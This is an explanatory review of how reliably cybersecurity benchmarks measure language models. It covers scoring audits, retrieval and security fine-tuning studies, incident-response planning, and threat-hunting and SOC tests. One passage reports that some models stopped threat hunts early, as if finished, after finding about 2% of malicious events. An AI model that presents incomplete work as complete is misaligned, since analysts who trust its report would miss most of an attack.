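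The audit also examined whether the 23 tasks measure different abilities. It used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns, called components, that explain the most variation in a set of numbers. A single component explained 95.25% of the variance in the scores. The researchers conclude that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way, so adding more tasks reveals little about particular security skills. Rankings can still change, because a few points can reorder models with similar scores.

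However, the 95.25% may mostly reflect differences in difficulty between the tasks. The researchers describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and say they put the columns on a common scale. That would remove the differences in the models' average scores but keep the differences between easy and hard tasks, which are very large. With standardised settings, all ten models scored at least 85% on CyberMetric and none scored above 8.3% on CTIBench's lists of techniques.

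The models' strengths also vary more than they would if a single general ability explained their scores. Across the ten models, standardised scores on SecEval and on CTIBench's weakness task correlate at only about 0.37, so the 95.25% figure is weak evidence that the tests all measure the same thing.

### Claims of specialised skill

Companies and researchers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that extra training has made a model better at security. The results on MMLU's security questions show how much such a claim can depend on the settings:

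| Model | Trained for security | Original score and rank | Standardised score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron | Yes | 87% (1st) | 76% (8th) |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | Yes | 81% (2nd) | 82% (6th) |
| Foundation-Sec | Yes | 80% (3rd) | 76% (9th) |
| Llama-3.3 | No | 78% (4th) | 81% (7th) |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 74% (5th) | 87% (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 70% (6th) | 90% (1st) |
| Primus-Merged | Yes | 66% (7th) | 74% (10th) |
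| Gemma-4 | No | 59% (8th) | 90% (2nd) |
| Qwen3.6 | No | 57% (9th) | 88% (3rd) |
| GPT-OSS | No | 36% (10th) | 86% (5th) |

With the original settings, security models took the first three places. With the standardised settings, all four security models fell by three to seven places and general models took the top five, mainly because the general models' scores rose. RedSage-Qwen3 fell four places even though its score rose by a point. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is up to ±7.5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-OSS, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 gained far more than this margin.

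Other claims hold up better. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) ranks Foundation-Sec first on CTIBench's weakness task, ahead of GPT-4o-mini and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The audit did not test those two models, but under its standardised settings Foundation-Sec scored 69.4%, compared with 63.1% for Llama-3.3 70B. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that a later version, which reasons before answering, also did better than Llama-3.3, by 75.3% to 68.4%.

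Foundation-Sec did not have this advantage on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions. The 2025 report places it among the top performers there, but in the audit it scored 56.4%, nine points below Llama-3.3 and second to last among the ten models. The audit compared it with stronger models than the report did, which explains part of the difference in rank. The results therefore support claims about Foundation-Sec's ability to match vulnerabilities to weaknesses, but not about its security knowledge in general.

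Faults can also make security models look worse than they are. CyberMetric's prompt specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%. With standardised settings and the X removed from the prompt, it scored 85.2%. A buyer comparing a security model with a general one therefore needs to know whether both ran with the same settings and what share of their answers was unreadable.

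### Limits of the audit

GPT-5.4 marked the standardised answers and was also one of the models under test, so it could have favoured itself. To check this, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the answers of the other nine models again. The two models agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 answers, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it marked its own answers.

But most of these answers were easy to mark. Two people also reviewed 120 difficult cases and found that GPT-5.4 had marked 113 correctly (94%). The second marking left out CTIBench's questions about threat groups, where the marker has to decide whether two names refer to the same group.

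The marking method does not explain most of the ranking changes. The researchers also marked the old and new answers with the same simple text-matching program, which they could do for every task except naming threat groups. On five of the eight benchmarks, the new answers changed the ranking more than switching the marking from this program to GPT-5.4 did. On AthenaBench, the correlation was 0.34 between the rankings from the old and new answers, and 0.99 between the rankings from the two marking methods.

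The standardised settings are also open to debate. A team that feeds answers directly into other software might want to mark badly formatted ones wrong, and an analyst might find an answer that names a related threat group useful. The researchers acknowledge that such alternatives are defensible. They recommend that benchmark creators publish all settings for each task and store the raw answers, so that others can mark them under different rules.

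Each standardised score comes from a single run, so the margins of error do not include variation between runs. The researchers also switched off the cloud services' content filters. A team with an ordinary account might get lower scores because the filters would block some questions.

The audit covers only eight benchmarks, but similar problems occur elsewhere in the field. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. These pitfalls include test data that a model may have seen in training and unclear descriptions of which model was used.

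### Whether the tests measure what defenders need

A benchmark can produce the same score every time and still test the wrong thing. Berriche and colleagues did not check for this problem, but other researchers have.

*MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of eight criteria for assessing benchmarks, including robustness to different prompts, reproducibility, reliability and validity. These are divided into 44 more specific criteria. Three people and GPT-4o used the checklist to rate security benchmarks from 1 to 5. SecEval averaged 3.2, CyberMetric 2.8, and SECURE and SecQA 2.7 each. The highest averages, 3.6 and 3.5, went to the security parts of HarmBench and WMDP, which concern harmful uses of models rather than the work of defenders.

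Most of the benchmarks did poorly on robustness to prompts and on reliability. Few tested several wordings of a question or reported how much scores varied. The overall averages are less informative because they combine very different qualities, and the choice of criteria could easily explain a small difference between two benchmarks. Raldua Veuthey and colleagues also found that GPT-4o sometimes gave inaccurate ratings, and warn that models tend to overrate a benchmark when its description has a positive tone.

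Most benchmarks received high ratings for reproducibility on the checklist, but the audit found that the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 61% of the settings. Both findings can hold because the checklist gives credit for publishing code and clear instructions, and published code can still fail with a new model. SecEval, for instance, stood out on the checklist for its evaluation design, but its five-token limit made GPT-5.4's score meaningless.

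SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* makes a more basic criticism. SentinelLABS is the research group of SentinelOne, which sells security products. In October 2026, SentinelOne introduced its own autonomous SOC platform (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne CEO Tomer Weingarten On Autonomous SOC AI*). The company therefore has a commercial interest in how customers judge AI for SOC work.

SentinelLABS reviewed CTIBench and three benchmarks from Microsoft and Meta, and argues that they test isolated tasks rather than how a security team works. In most of them, the model receives a question and the evidence it needs. An analyst has to decide which alerts to investigate, which logs to collect and when to pass a case to someone else, often while new information is still coming in. One of the benchmarks, *CyberSOCEval* (2025), uses multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports, which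 it presents as representative of SOC work.

None of the four benchmarks measures how long it takes to detect an attack, contain it or repair the damage. SentinelLABS also objects that wrong answers usually carry no penalty, although "I don't know, let me check" is sometimes the best response in real work. Anyone can verify these points by looking at what the benchmarks measure, without having to trust the company.

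Some of its other claims are overstated. It calls CTIBench "yet another MCQ", but only one of CTIBench's five tasks is multiple choice. It also says that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models, although it reviewed only four benchmarks. In CTIBench, GPT-4o wrote the multiple-choice questions, but ordinary programs mark the answers. A model that writes questions can still introduce bias, but this is a different problem from having a model mark the answers.

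*MEQA* rates a benchmark highly for convergent validity if models that score well on it also do well in practical work. Researchers could use this criterion to test the main criticism on CTIBench by giving several models to comparable groups of analysts and checking whether the groups with the highest-scoring models resolve incidents faster and with fewer mistakes. Neither Raldua Veuthey and colleagues nor SentinelLABS made this comparison.

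## Whether retrieval and security training reduce the errors

Most security benchmarks test a model without the catalogues an analyst would have open. Developers can supply the relevant entries through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or train a model further on security material so it has less to look up.

### How a search can miss the right entry

Suppose a threat report contains the phrase "harvested credentials from memory", and an analyst asks which ATT&CK technique this is. The answer is T1003.001, "LSASS Memory". LSASS is the part of Windows that checks passwords, and it keeps login details in memory. An ordinary retrieval system works like this:

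1. In advance, a program cuts the catalogues and reports into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning.
2. The program turns the analyst's question into a list of numbers in the same way.
3. It compares the question *q* with each passage *p* by cosine similarity, (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| |*p*|). The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.
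4. It adds the most similar passages, often five, to the prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

The phrase in the report and the title of the right entry share only the word "memory". Entries about other ways of stealing passwords may match the question more closely, and if the right entry ranks sixth, the model never receives it.

In CTIConnect, Cheng and colleagues measured how high the system ranked the right entry. The average rank was 4.2 when the question came from one catalogue and the answer from another, 6.5 when the question quoted a threat report, and 9.2 when the system had to find other reports about the same group, malware or campaign. Aliases make those reports hard to find, as do the advertisements and menus on the web pages.

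### Restating the question in the catalogue's terms

CTIConnect has 1,860 questions in nine tasks, and specialists checked every question. In four tasks, the model links an entry in one catalogue to an entry in another. In two, it assigns catalogue entries to a passage from a threat report. Cheng and colleagues call this attribution, which here does not mean naming the attackers. In the other three, called synthesis, the model combines reports from several companies.

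The researchers designed a different search method for each type of task:

- For linking, the model first rewrites the question in the vocabulary of the catalogue, and the program searches for the rewritten version.
- For attribution, the model splits the passage into separate actions, rewrites each one and searches for each separately.
- For synthesis, a program extracts the names of groups, malware and vulnerabilities from every report and replaces aliases with a single name. It then looks for reports that share names with the one in question, and rare names count for more.

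For example, if a flaw lets attackers discover valid usernames by timing a server's responses, the model rewrites its description as "observable discrepancy", and the search finds CWE-203, "Observable Discrepancy". The model has to produce the concept but not the number, which suits language models if they are better at concepts than at identifiers.

Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered 691 of the questions. These are their average scores out of 100:

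| Task | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | Specialised retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking: vulnerability to weakness | 10 | 67 | 97 |
| Linking: weakness to vulnerability | 2 | 61 | 94 |
| Linking: attack pattern to ATT&CK technique | 6 | 69 | 98 |
| Linking: weakness to attack pattern | 0 | 64 | 97 |
| Attribution: report to ATT&CK technique | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Attribution: report to weakness | 44 | 54 | 57 |
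| Synthesis: history of a campaign | – | 57 | 63 |
| Synthesis: profile of a group | – | 52 | 64 |
| Synthesis: development of malware | – | 35 | 39 |

Cheng and colleagues report that the specialised methods improved on ordinary retrieval by up to 35.2 points for linking (Claude 3.5 Haiku), 16.0 for attribution (GPT-5) and 11.3 for synthesis (Llama 3 405B). The average gains were about 31, 4.5 and 7 points. Specialised retrieval nearly solved the linking tasks but helped much less with threat reports.

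Three models also answered the full set of questions. With specialised retrieval, GPT-5 scored 77.9% overall, compared with 81.4% on the smaller set. The other two scored 1.0 and 1.5 points lower than on the smaller set, and the three models ranked in the same order.

With GPT-4o, the researchers also tried re-sorting the search results with a second program and, separately, letting the model refine its search up to three times. They conclude that such general methods close only a small part of the gap between ordinary and specialised retrieval. This is true for linking, where ordinary retrieval scored 67.7%, repeated searching 73.2% and the specialised method 97.7%. But for attribution the scores were 61.0%, 63.5% and 65.5%, so repeated searching closed more than half of the gap, and for synthesis it closed half. A team that works mainly with threat reports might reasonably start with repeated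 searching.

### What the linking scores measure

The near-zero scores without documents look much worse than earlier results. GPT-5 matched only 15% of vulnerabilities to their weaknesses in CTIConnect, but 71.6% in AthenaBench. The form of the questions may explain the gap. *CTIArena* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of CTIConnect, gives the sample question "Which CWE is the root cause of CVE-2025-52988?", which identifies the vulnerability only by number, while AthenaBench supplies a description. If CTIConnect's questions take the same form, models that can interpret descriptions but cannot recall arbitrary identifiers would be expected to show this gap.

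Another sample question asks for a CVE that is an instance of CWE-192, a type of error in converting whole numbers. Several vulnerabilities could be correct, but the answer key names only one. A model without documents has almost no chance of choosing the same one, so the average of 2% on this task is a poor measure of what the models know.

It is also unclear how much a language model adds to some of the linking tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' illustration, the record of a vulnerability already contains the number of its weakness, so an ordinary database query could look up the CVE number and return that field. A model would be more useful for new vulnerabilities that have no official label yet, but a benchmark that takes its answers from official labels cannot include those vulnerabilities.

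Some of the published figures also conflict. In their comparison of older and newer questions, Cheng and colleagues list scores of 97–100% for ordinary retrieval on the two tasks that link vulnerabilities and weaknesses. The other scores in that comparison match GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o scores 69% and 63% on these two tasks in the main results. If the higher figures are right, rewriting the question brings almost no benefit on these tasks.

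The answer keys for reports may contain errors too. A sample answer in CTIArena gives the ATT&CK number for exploiting a public-facing application as T1100, but the correct number is T1190.

### Entries not found and entries misused

A retrieval system can fail because the search misses the right entry, or because the model receives the entry and still answers wrongly. GPT-4o's results allow a rough separation of the two:

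| Type of task | Found by ordinary retrieval | Score | Found by specialised retrieval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 84.5% | 67.7% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Attribution | 79.0% | 61.0% | 89.0% | 65.5% |
| Synthesis | 73.3% | 53.3% | 76.3% | 57.3% |

In linking, ordinary retrieval missed the right entry in 15.5% of cases. In at least another 17% of cases, the search found the right entry but the model still answered incorrectly, probably because the results also contained very similar entries. Rewriting the question fixed both problems by moving the right entry closer to the top of the results.

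For attribution, by contrast, the specialised search found the right entry ten points more often, but GPT-4o's score rose by only 4.5 points. With that search, the model failed on roughly a quarter of the material even though the search had found the right entry, so improving the search further would not fix most of its errors.

Retrieved documents can also make answers worse. GPT-5 scored 83% at naming the ATT&CK techniques in report passages when it had no documents, 74% with ordinary retrieval and 90% with specialised retrieval. Cheng and colleagues explain that each wrong entry in the search results can end up in the answer as a wrong technique. Splitting passages into separate actions raised attribution precision from 34.2% to 71.8%.

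In 100 selected cases examined in more detail, stronger models made better use of correct evidence and were less affected by wrong evidence. When the search returned the right evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, while the weakest models scored 61%. When the evidence was wrong, GPT-5 still scored 42%, presumably by relying on what it had learned in training, while Llama 3 8B scored 18%.

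For simple lookups, however, the retrieval method matters more than the model. Llama 3 8B averaged 89% on the linking tasks with specialised retrieval, compared with 73% for GPT-5 with ordinary retrieval. But Llama 3 8B reached only 28% at naming techniques in reports, even with specialised retrieval. A team could use a small model to look up catalogue entries but would need a stronger one to interpret reports.

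The specialised search for reports is cheap to set up. Extracting the names from all 321 reports cost about $24 with GPT-4o and $1.40 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but using GPT-4o-mini lowered the average score by 1.6 points.

### Training on security text

Training can add facts to a model's memory, improve its reasoning, or simply teach it the answer format a benchmark expects. Any of these can raise the score, so a higher score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

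Foundation-Sec started from Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers continued the model's original training, the prediction of the next word, on a large collection of security text, and then taught it to follow instructions. A later version also learned to reason before answering. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, the reasoning version beat Llama 3.1 8B on eight of ten security benchmarks. These are three of the gains, in percentage points:

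| CTIBench task | Gain over Llama 3.1 8B | Part of it gained over the earlier Foundation-Sec |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 35.9 | 13.3 |
| Weaknesses | 22.2 | 4.8 |
| Multiple choice | 8.3 | not given |

Reasoning accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement on weaknesses, so most of that improvement came from the earlier security training. Reasoning accounts for more than a third of the improvement on techniques, where a model has to find several behaviours in one description. The small gain on multiple choice suggests that the training improved Foundation-Sec's ability to assign official labels more than its general knowledge of threats.

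RedSage is a version of the Qwen3 8B model trained further on a large amount of security text and on artificial conversations about security. Ovadia and colleagues tested it alongside their own model, MiST, which also builds on Qwen3 and has versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

MiST's training text is smaller but more carefully prepared. Ovadia and colleagues collected vulnerability records, the MITRE catalogues, rules for detecting attacks, and security guidance. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model turned this material into paraphrases, textbook chapters, questions with short answers, and explanations of severity scores and labels. The same model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded anything below 8. They call training on this text mid-training because it comes between general training and training on conversations. A final stage taught MiST general preferences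 about good answers and hardly changed its security scores.

The results below are averages of five runs, with the models' separate reasoning modes switched off. The second row shows a model that had the same training on conversations as MiST but no mid-training. Most of the figures in that row are derived from the differences that Ovadia and colleagues published.

| Model (8 billion parameters) | CTIBench multiple choice | Weaknesses | Techniques | Threat groups | Statements with the CVE record | Average of 13 tests |
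|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 58.2% | 53.5% | 9.4% | 15.0% | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| MiST without mid-training | 74.1% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 22.0% | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| MiST before the final stage | 78.9% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 23.8% | 85.4% | 62.4% |
| RedSage | 62.0% | 73.2% | 51.6% | 22.8% | 81.1% | 56.5% |
| Foundation-Sec | 58.2% | 67.9% | 37.3% | 26.4% | 80.1% | 53.5% |

RedSage averaged 7.9 points higher than Qwen3. The finished MiST models gained 13.1 points at 8 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 32 billion.

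Mid-training added 4.8 points to MiST's average, but the model was already 9.0 points ahead of Qwen3 without it. The conversations, many about security, may therefore have contributed more than mid-training, to which Ovadia and colleagues attribute the gains. The comparison with Qwen3 is inexact because MiST started from the unfinished version of Qwen3 8B, which lacked the finished version's training in following instructions.

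Results by type of task give a better idea of what the models learned. When given the CVE record, MiST did about as well as Qwen3, and RedSage did slightly worse. Their large gains were in naming techniques and weaknesses, which requires remembering catalogue entries. This suggests that they got better at recalling facts and labels rather than at reading. It fits the results of Mezzi and colleagues, whose fine-tuning made models worse at extracting facts from full reports.

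Format could also explain some of the gains, since all four security models in the audit by Berriche and colleagues dropped in one ranking when scoring was standardised. This is less likely for MiST's multiple-choice results, because the researchers deliberately kept that format out of the synthetic text. Letting Qwen3 use its reasoning mode might still narrow the gap.

To keep test questions out of the training text, Ovadia and colleagues also removed the vulnerability records that CTIBench uses in its weakness and severity tasks, and discarded about 3.8% of their training examples in total. But they still trained MiST on paraphrases of ATT&CK, the source of AthenaBench's attack scenarios. A high score is useful to a team that wants a model to know ATT&CK, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could recognise an attack in a company's logs. The researchers warn against treating the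 results as proof that MiST is ready for live security work.

Threat groups remained difficult for every model in the table. The best score was 26.4%, so security training on this scale did not make up for the small number of reports about each group.

### Training with answers that a program can check

For Minerva, Alam and colleagues relied on rewards instead. Their 32,000 questions cover 16 tasks, with answers such as a weakness number, a CVSS vector or a set of mitigations. Each step of training works as follows:

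1. The model writes eight answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward from 0 to 1. Some tasks allow partial credit, for example when the technique is right but the more specific sub-technique is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the others: advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

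If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. This is a serious problem for rare labels, since there are 944 weakness numbers to choose from.

Alam and colleagues therefore added a second method for questions on which none of the eight answers was fully correct. They showed a copy of the model the right answer and had it write a short justification. A program discarded justifications that ended in a wrong answer, were of poor quality or revealed that the model had been shown the answer. They then trained the model to respond to the original question, without the answer shown, using the remaining justifications. Severity questions did not need this method,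 because their reward already depends on how close the predicted score is to the correct one.

The average score across four base models and 12 benchmarks rose by 15.8 points. Training with rewards alone would have raised it by 11.5 points, and the justifications added the other 4.3.

Rewards mainly strengthen answers that a model already gives some of the time. Part of the 11.5 points may therefore come from more reliable recall of facts that the models had already stored. Calderon and colleagues found the same recall problem with Wikipedia facts. The models may also have learned which labels MITRE and NIST prefer, and how to format an answer so that the program can parse it. The justifications start from the right answer, so they can add facts that a model did not have. Researchers could measure the effect of format by counting the base models' answers that were correct but that the program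 could not parse.

Even a model trained in this way will still need retrieval, or more training, when MITRE changes an entry.

### Filtering out useless actions during an incident

During an incident, a team needs to know what to do next as well as which technique the attackers used. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, combine training, retrieval and planning in one system:

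1. Training: The researchers attacked a test network of 64 machines and wrote 500 examples that pair logs with suitable responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 helped to expand these to 68,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters.
2. Retrieval: The system extracts details such as vulnerability numbers from the logs, looks them up in a public threat database and adds the results to the prompt. For instance, a model that has never encountered Log4Shell might only recommend isolating the affected machine, but with the retrieved information it can suggest specific fixes.
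3. Planning: The model proposes three possible actions. For each one, it simulates the rest of the recovery three times, and the system chooses the action with the shortest average recovery.

Recovery has six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring services. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not change the expected time until all six are complete. This differs from the usual meaning of hallucination because a harmless but pointless scan counts as hallucinated even if everything the model wrote about it is true.

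They prove that the system will choose a useful action if at least one of the candidates is useful and

δ > 2η × *J* × (*J̃* + 1)

Here δ is the smallest amount of time that a useful action saves, *J* is the longest expected recovery time from any stage, and *J̃* is the longest according to the model's simulations. The error in the model's predictions, η, is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next, and ranges from 0 to 2. The proof also assumes that both recovery times are finite and that there are enough simulations to give reliable averages.

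This condition is very strict. Suppose that recovery takes at most 13 steps, both in reality and in the simulations, and that a useful action saves one step. Then η must be below 1 ÷ (2 × 13 × 14), or about 0.003, so the model would have to predict the effects of its actions almost perfectly. The system can still work when the condition does not hold, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

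Under the definition, an action that makes recovery longer does not count as hallucinated, because it changes the expected recovery time. But the proof assumes that every action that is not hallucinated saves time, so it does not cover harmful actions, such as wiping a machine before anyone has copied the evidence.

A second result is that if each of *N* candidates has a probability *h* of being useless, the chance that all of them are useless is *h*^*N*. To estimate *h*, the researchers check a sample of *L* actions. The probability that the true value exceeds the estimate by at least ε is no more than e^(−2ε²*L*). With 30 actions, as in their experiment, 99% confidence requires a margin of about 28 percentage points. If 10% of the sample were useless, *h* could be as high as 38%, and the chance that all three candidates are useless would be at most about 5%. With five candidates, it would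 be below 1%.

This calculation assumes that *h* is the same for every incident. If the model instead always proposed useless actions for one incident in ten and never for the others, the average *h* would still be 10%. But all three candidates would be useless in 10% of incidents rather than 0.1%, and generating more candidates would not help. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unfamiliar attacks.

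Hammar and colleagues tested the system on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. They measured recovery time as the number of actions in the plan, counting unnecessary actions twice.

| System | Recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 13.46 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
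| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| Complete system without retrieval | 14.68 | – | – |
| Complete system without planning | 20.87 | – | – |
| Complete system without fine-tuning | 25.68 | – | – |

The system's average recovery time, counted in actions, was 22% shorter than o3's and 17% shorter than Gemini's. Disconnecting a cable and copying a hard drive each count as one action, so these figures don't show how many minutes the system would save. Its rate of failed recoveries was almost the same as Gemini's.

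Without planning, the small model did worse than all three larger ones, so its lead depends on planning. The larger models might also improve with the same planning step.

Fine-tuning made the largest difference, but it seems to have taught the model little about which type of action to take. On 500 held-out examples, the model's score for choosing the right type, such as containment or restoration, rose only from 0.93 to 0.97 after fine-tuning, while the share of actions that matched the expected answer rose from 16% to 89%. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the main benefit was learning the style of the actions in the training data. Style can matter, since a precise instruction is easier to carry out than a vague one. But the researchers judged the plans against reference answers, so a model trained on similar answers may have had an advantage.

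Retrieval contributed least, probably because the test incidents involved older, well-known attacks such as Shellshock, a flaw from 2014. It might help much more with a vulnerability disclosed after the model's training cutoff. The researchers have not yet tested the system in a working SOC, and they recommend that people continue to oversee critical decisions.

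## Evidence from simulated and real security operations

GPT-5 answered 92.0% of AthenaBench's multiple-choice questions correctly and named the right technique in 76.0% of its attack scenarios. But *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the organisers of the Black Hat MEA security conference, reports that GPT-5 found only 2.24% of the malicious events when it searched a set of Windows logs by itself. A high knowledge score therefore doesn't guarantee useful work. Simulated investigations are closer to a security team's work, and trials with analysts show what happens when people rely on a model's answers.

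### Hunting for attacks without hints

Threat hunting means looking for intruders that no alert has revealed. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, tested models on this task with recordings of 106 real attack procedures. A simulator combines several procedures into one campaign, shifts the times and disguises the names in the logs, so that a model cannot simply recognise a published recording. Each hunt works like this:

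1. The model receives a threat briefing and a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records.
2. It searches the database by writing queries in SQL, a standard database language. Black Hat MEA gives the limit as 50 queries.
3. It submits the exact time of every event that it considers malicious.
4. A program compares these times with an answer key derived from Sigma rules, which describe how attacks appear in logs.

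To pass, a model needs a recall of at least 50% on every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues regard as the minimum for letting it hunt without supervision. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as Collection (gathering data to steal).

The evaluation covered 26 campaigns and five models: GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach 50% on any. Opus correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found all of them in any run.

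The security company Simbian launched the benchmark with results for 11 models, which also all failed. Black Hat MEA reports slightly different figures from that launch:

| Model | Coverage | Malicious events found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 1.44% | $0.19 |

In *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, Jacobs (2026) describes coverage as the average share of attack evidence that a model detected per tactic. Opus had its highest coverage on Resource Development (63%), in which attackers prepare tools and accounts, and its lowest on Collection (25%).

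The coverage score probably credits a model for detecting part of an attack, even if it misses most of the log entries the attack produced. Coverage cannot be the share of individual events found, because if Opus had found at least 25% of the events in every tactic, it would have found at least 25% overall, not 4.49%. Coverage may be closer to what a hunter needs, because an analyst who finds one malicious event can trace others from it. Even so, Opus missed more than half of the evidence by this measure.

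Jacobs also reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their investigations too early, as if the task were complete, after finding about 2% of the malicious events. A hunter never knows how many there are, so finding a few is no reason to stop. An analyst who accepted such a result as complete would miss the rest of the attack.

Simbian sells AI agents for threat hunting and SOC work. It argues that a model needs a "harness", software that supplies information about the organisation and keeps the investigation going. This may well be true, but scores for models tested without a harness don't show how much one would help. The Claude and GPT models tested have since had several successors.

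### Investigations with questions to follow

Newer models did far better when they had specific questions to answer. In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Boss of the SOC, a competition from the log-software company Splunk. Its 31 scored questions concern a website attack and a ransomware attack on a fictional company. The models could search the logs and, to a limited extent, the web. They earned points for right answers and lost some if they needed hints.

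The competition's data have been public since 2017, so the models' training data may have included the answers. To check this, Kassianik and colleagues also had models answer without logs or any other tools. One version of this test provided the official answers to earlier questions, while the other provided only the question.

| Model | Question only | Without tools, with earlier answers | With logs and tools |
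|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

GPT-5.5 earned more than half the points without seeing any evidence. Kassianik and colleagues say this is consistent with contamination (test material in the training data) but does not prove it. For Terra, Luna and Fable 5, most of the score seems to come from the logs. However, a model that is reluctant to guess will also score low without tools, and it may still recognise a memorised answer when it appears in a log.

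More searching did not necessarily help. Opus 4.8 made 603 tool calls over 93 attempts, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored only 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score by less than a point. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success depends more on choosing the right searches than on how much the model reasons.

The scores also changed between runs. The researchers tested the three GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI had verified their account, and each model scored 12 to 14 points lower. The cause could be the verification, a change in OpenAI's service or something else that differed between the dates. A lead of a few points in the table is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

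The difference between 4% and 94% on two tests within three months does not show that models improved that much, because the tests gave them different amounts of guidance. Competitors in Boss of the SOC know that an attack took place and what to look for, and the models also received answers to earlier questions for 23 of the 31 questions. Running the same models on both tests would show how much of the difference comes from this guidance.

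Three other benchmarks cover different parts of SOC work:

- *ExCyTIn-Bench* has 7,542 questions about attacks recorded in 57 tables of cloud logs. To answer, a model has to follow a chain of evidence through several tables. Microsoft (2025) reported an average reward of 56.2% for GPT-5. The best published result has since risen to 60.6%, which Paper Notes' *ExCyTIn-Bench* attributes to Claude Opus 4.5.
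- In *CTI-REALM*, a model reads a threat report, explores logs and writes a rule that detects the attack. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues tested 16 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.637 out of 1. In the latest results on Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* page, the top score is 0.685. It must belong to Claude Mythos Preview, because the other two Claude models in the top three are Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Scores averaged 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but only 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where the evidence is spread over more sources.
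- On *CyberSOCEval*, whose multiple-choice format SentinelLABS criticises, models in 2025 scored about 15–28% on the 609 malware questions and 43–53% on the 588 questions about threat reports, according to Cyber Security News.

Claude models lead both the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* and *CTI-REALM*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also beat GPT-5.4 on most knowledge tests in the audit by Berriche and colleagues. This is weak evidence that knowledge scores help predict which model will do better at security operations, because the tests used different versions of the models. Knowledge scores are a poor guide to how much of that work a model can do.

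In CTI-REALM, removing the tools for consulting threat intelligence lowered every model's score, by up to 0.150, and mostly made the final detection rules worse. Giving a smaller model human-written advice on how to proceed closed about a third of the gap between it and a much larger one.

### Researching a threat from start to finish

A threat intelligence team has to choose which news to follow up, find more information about it and write a report. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, built a benchmark from this work at a large technology company. Most of them work at Microsoft. They divide the job into three stages:

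1. Triage: The model decides whether an article contains enough useful information about a threat, and gives accepted articles a priority score. Experts had already judged 488 articles.
2. Deep search: Starting from one article, the model searches the web for pages that add something new. There are 55 starting articles.
3. Drafting: The model extracts indicators of compromise (traces such as the address of an attacker's server), names the ATT&CK techniques, profiles the attackers and explains the cause of the incident. The answer key contains 1,310 indicators and 1,565 techniques, and 412 articles serve for the written profiles and explanations.

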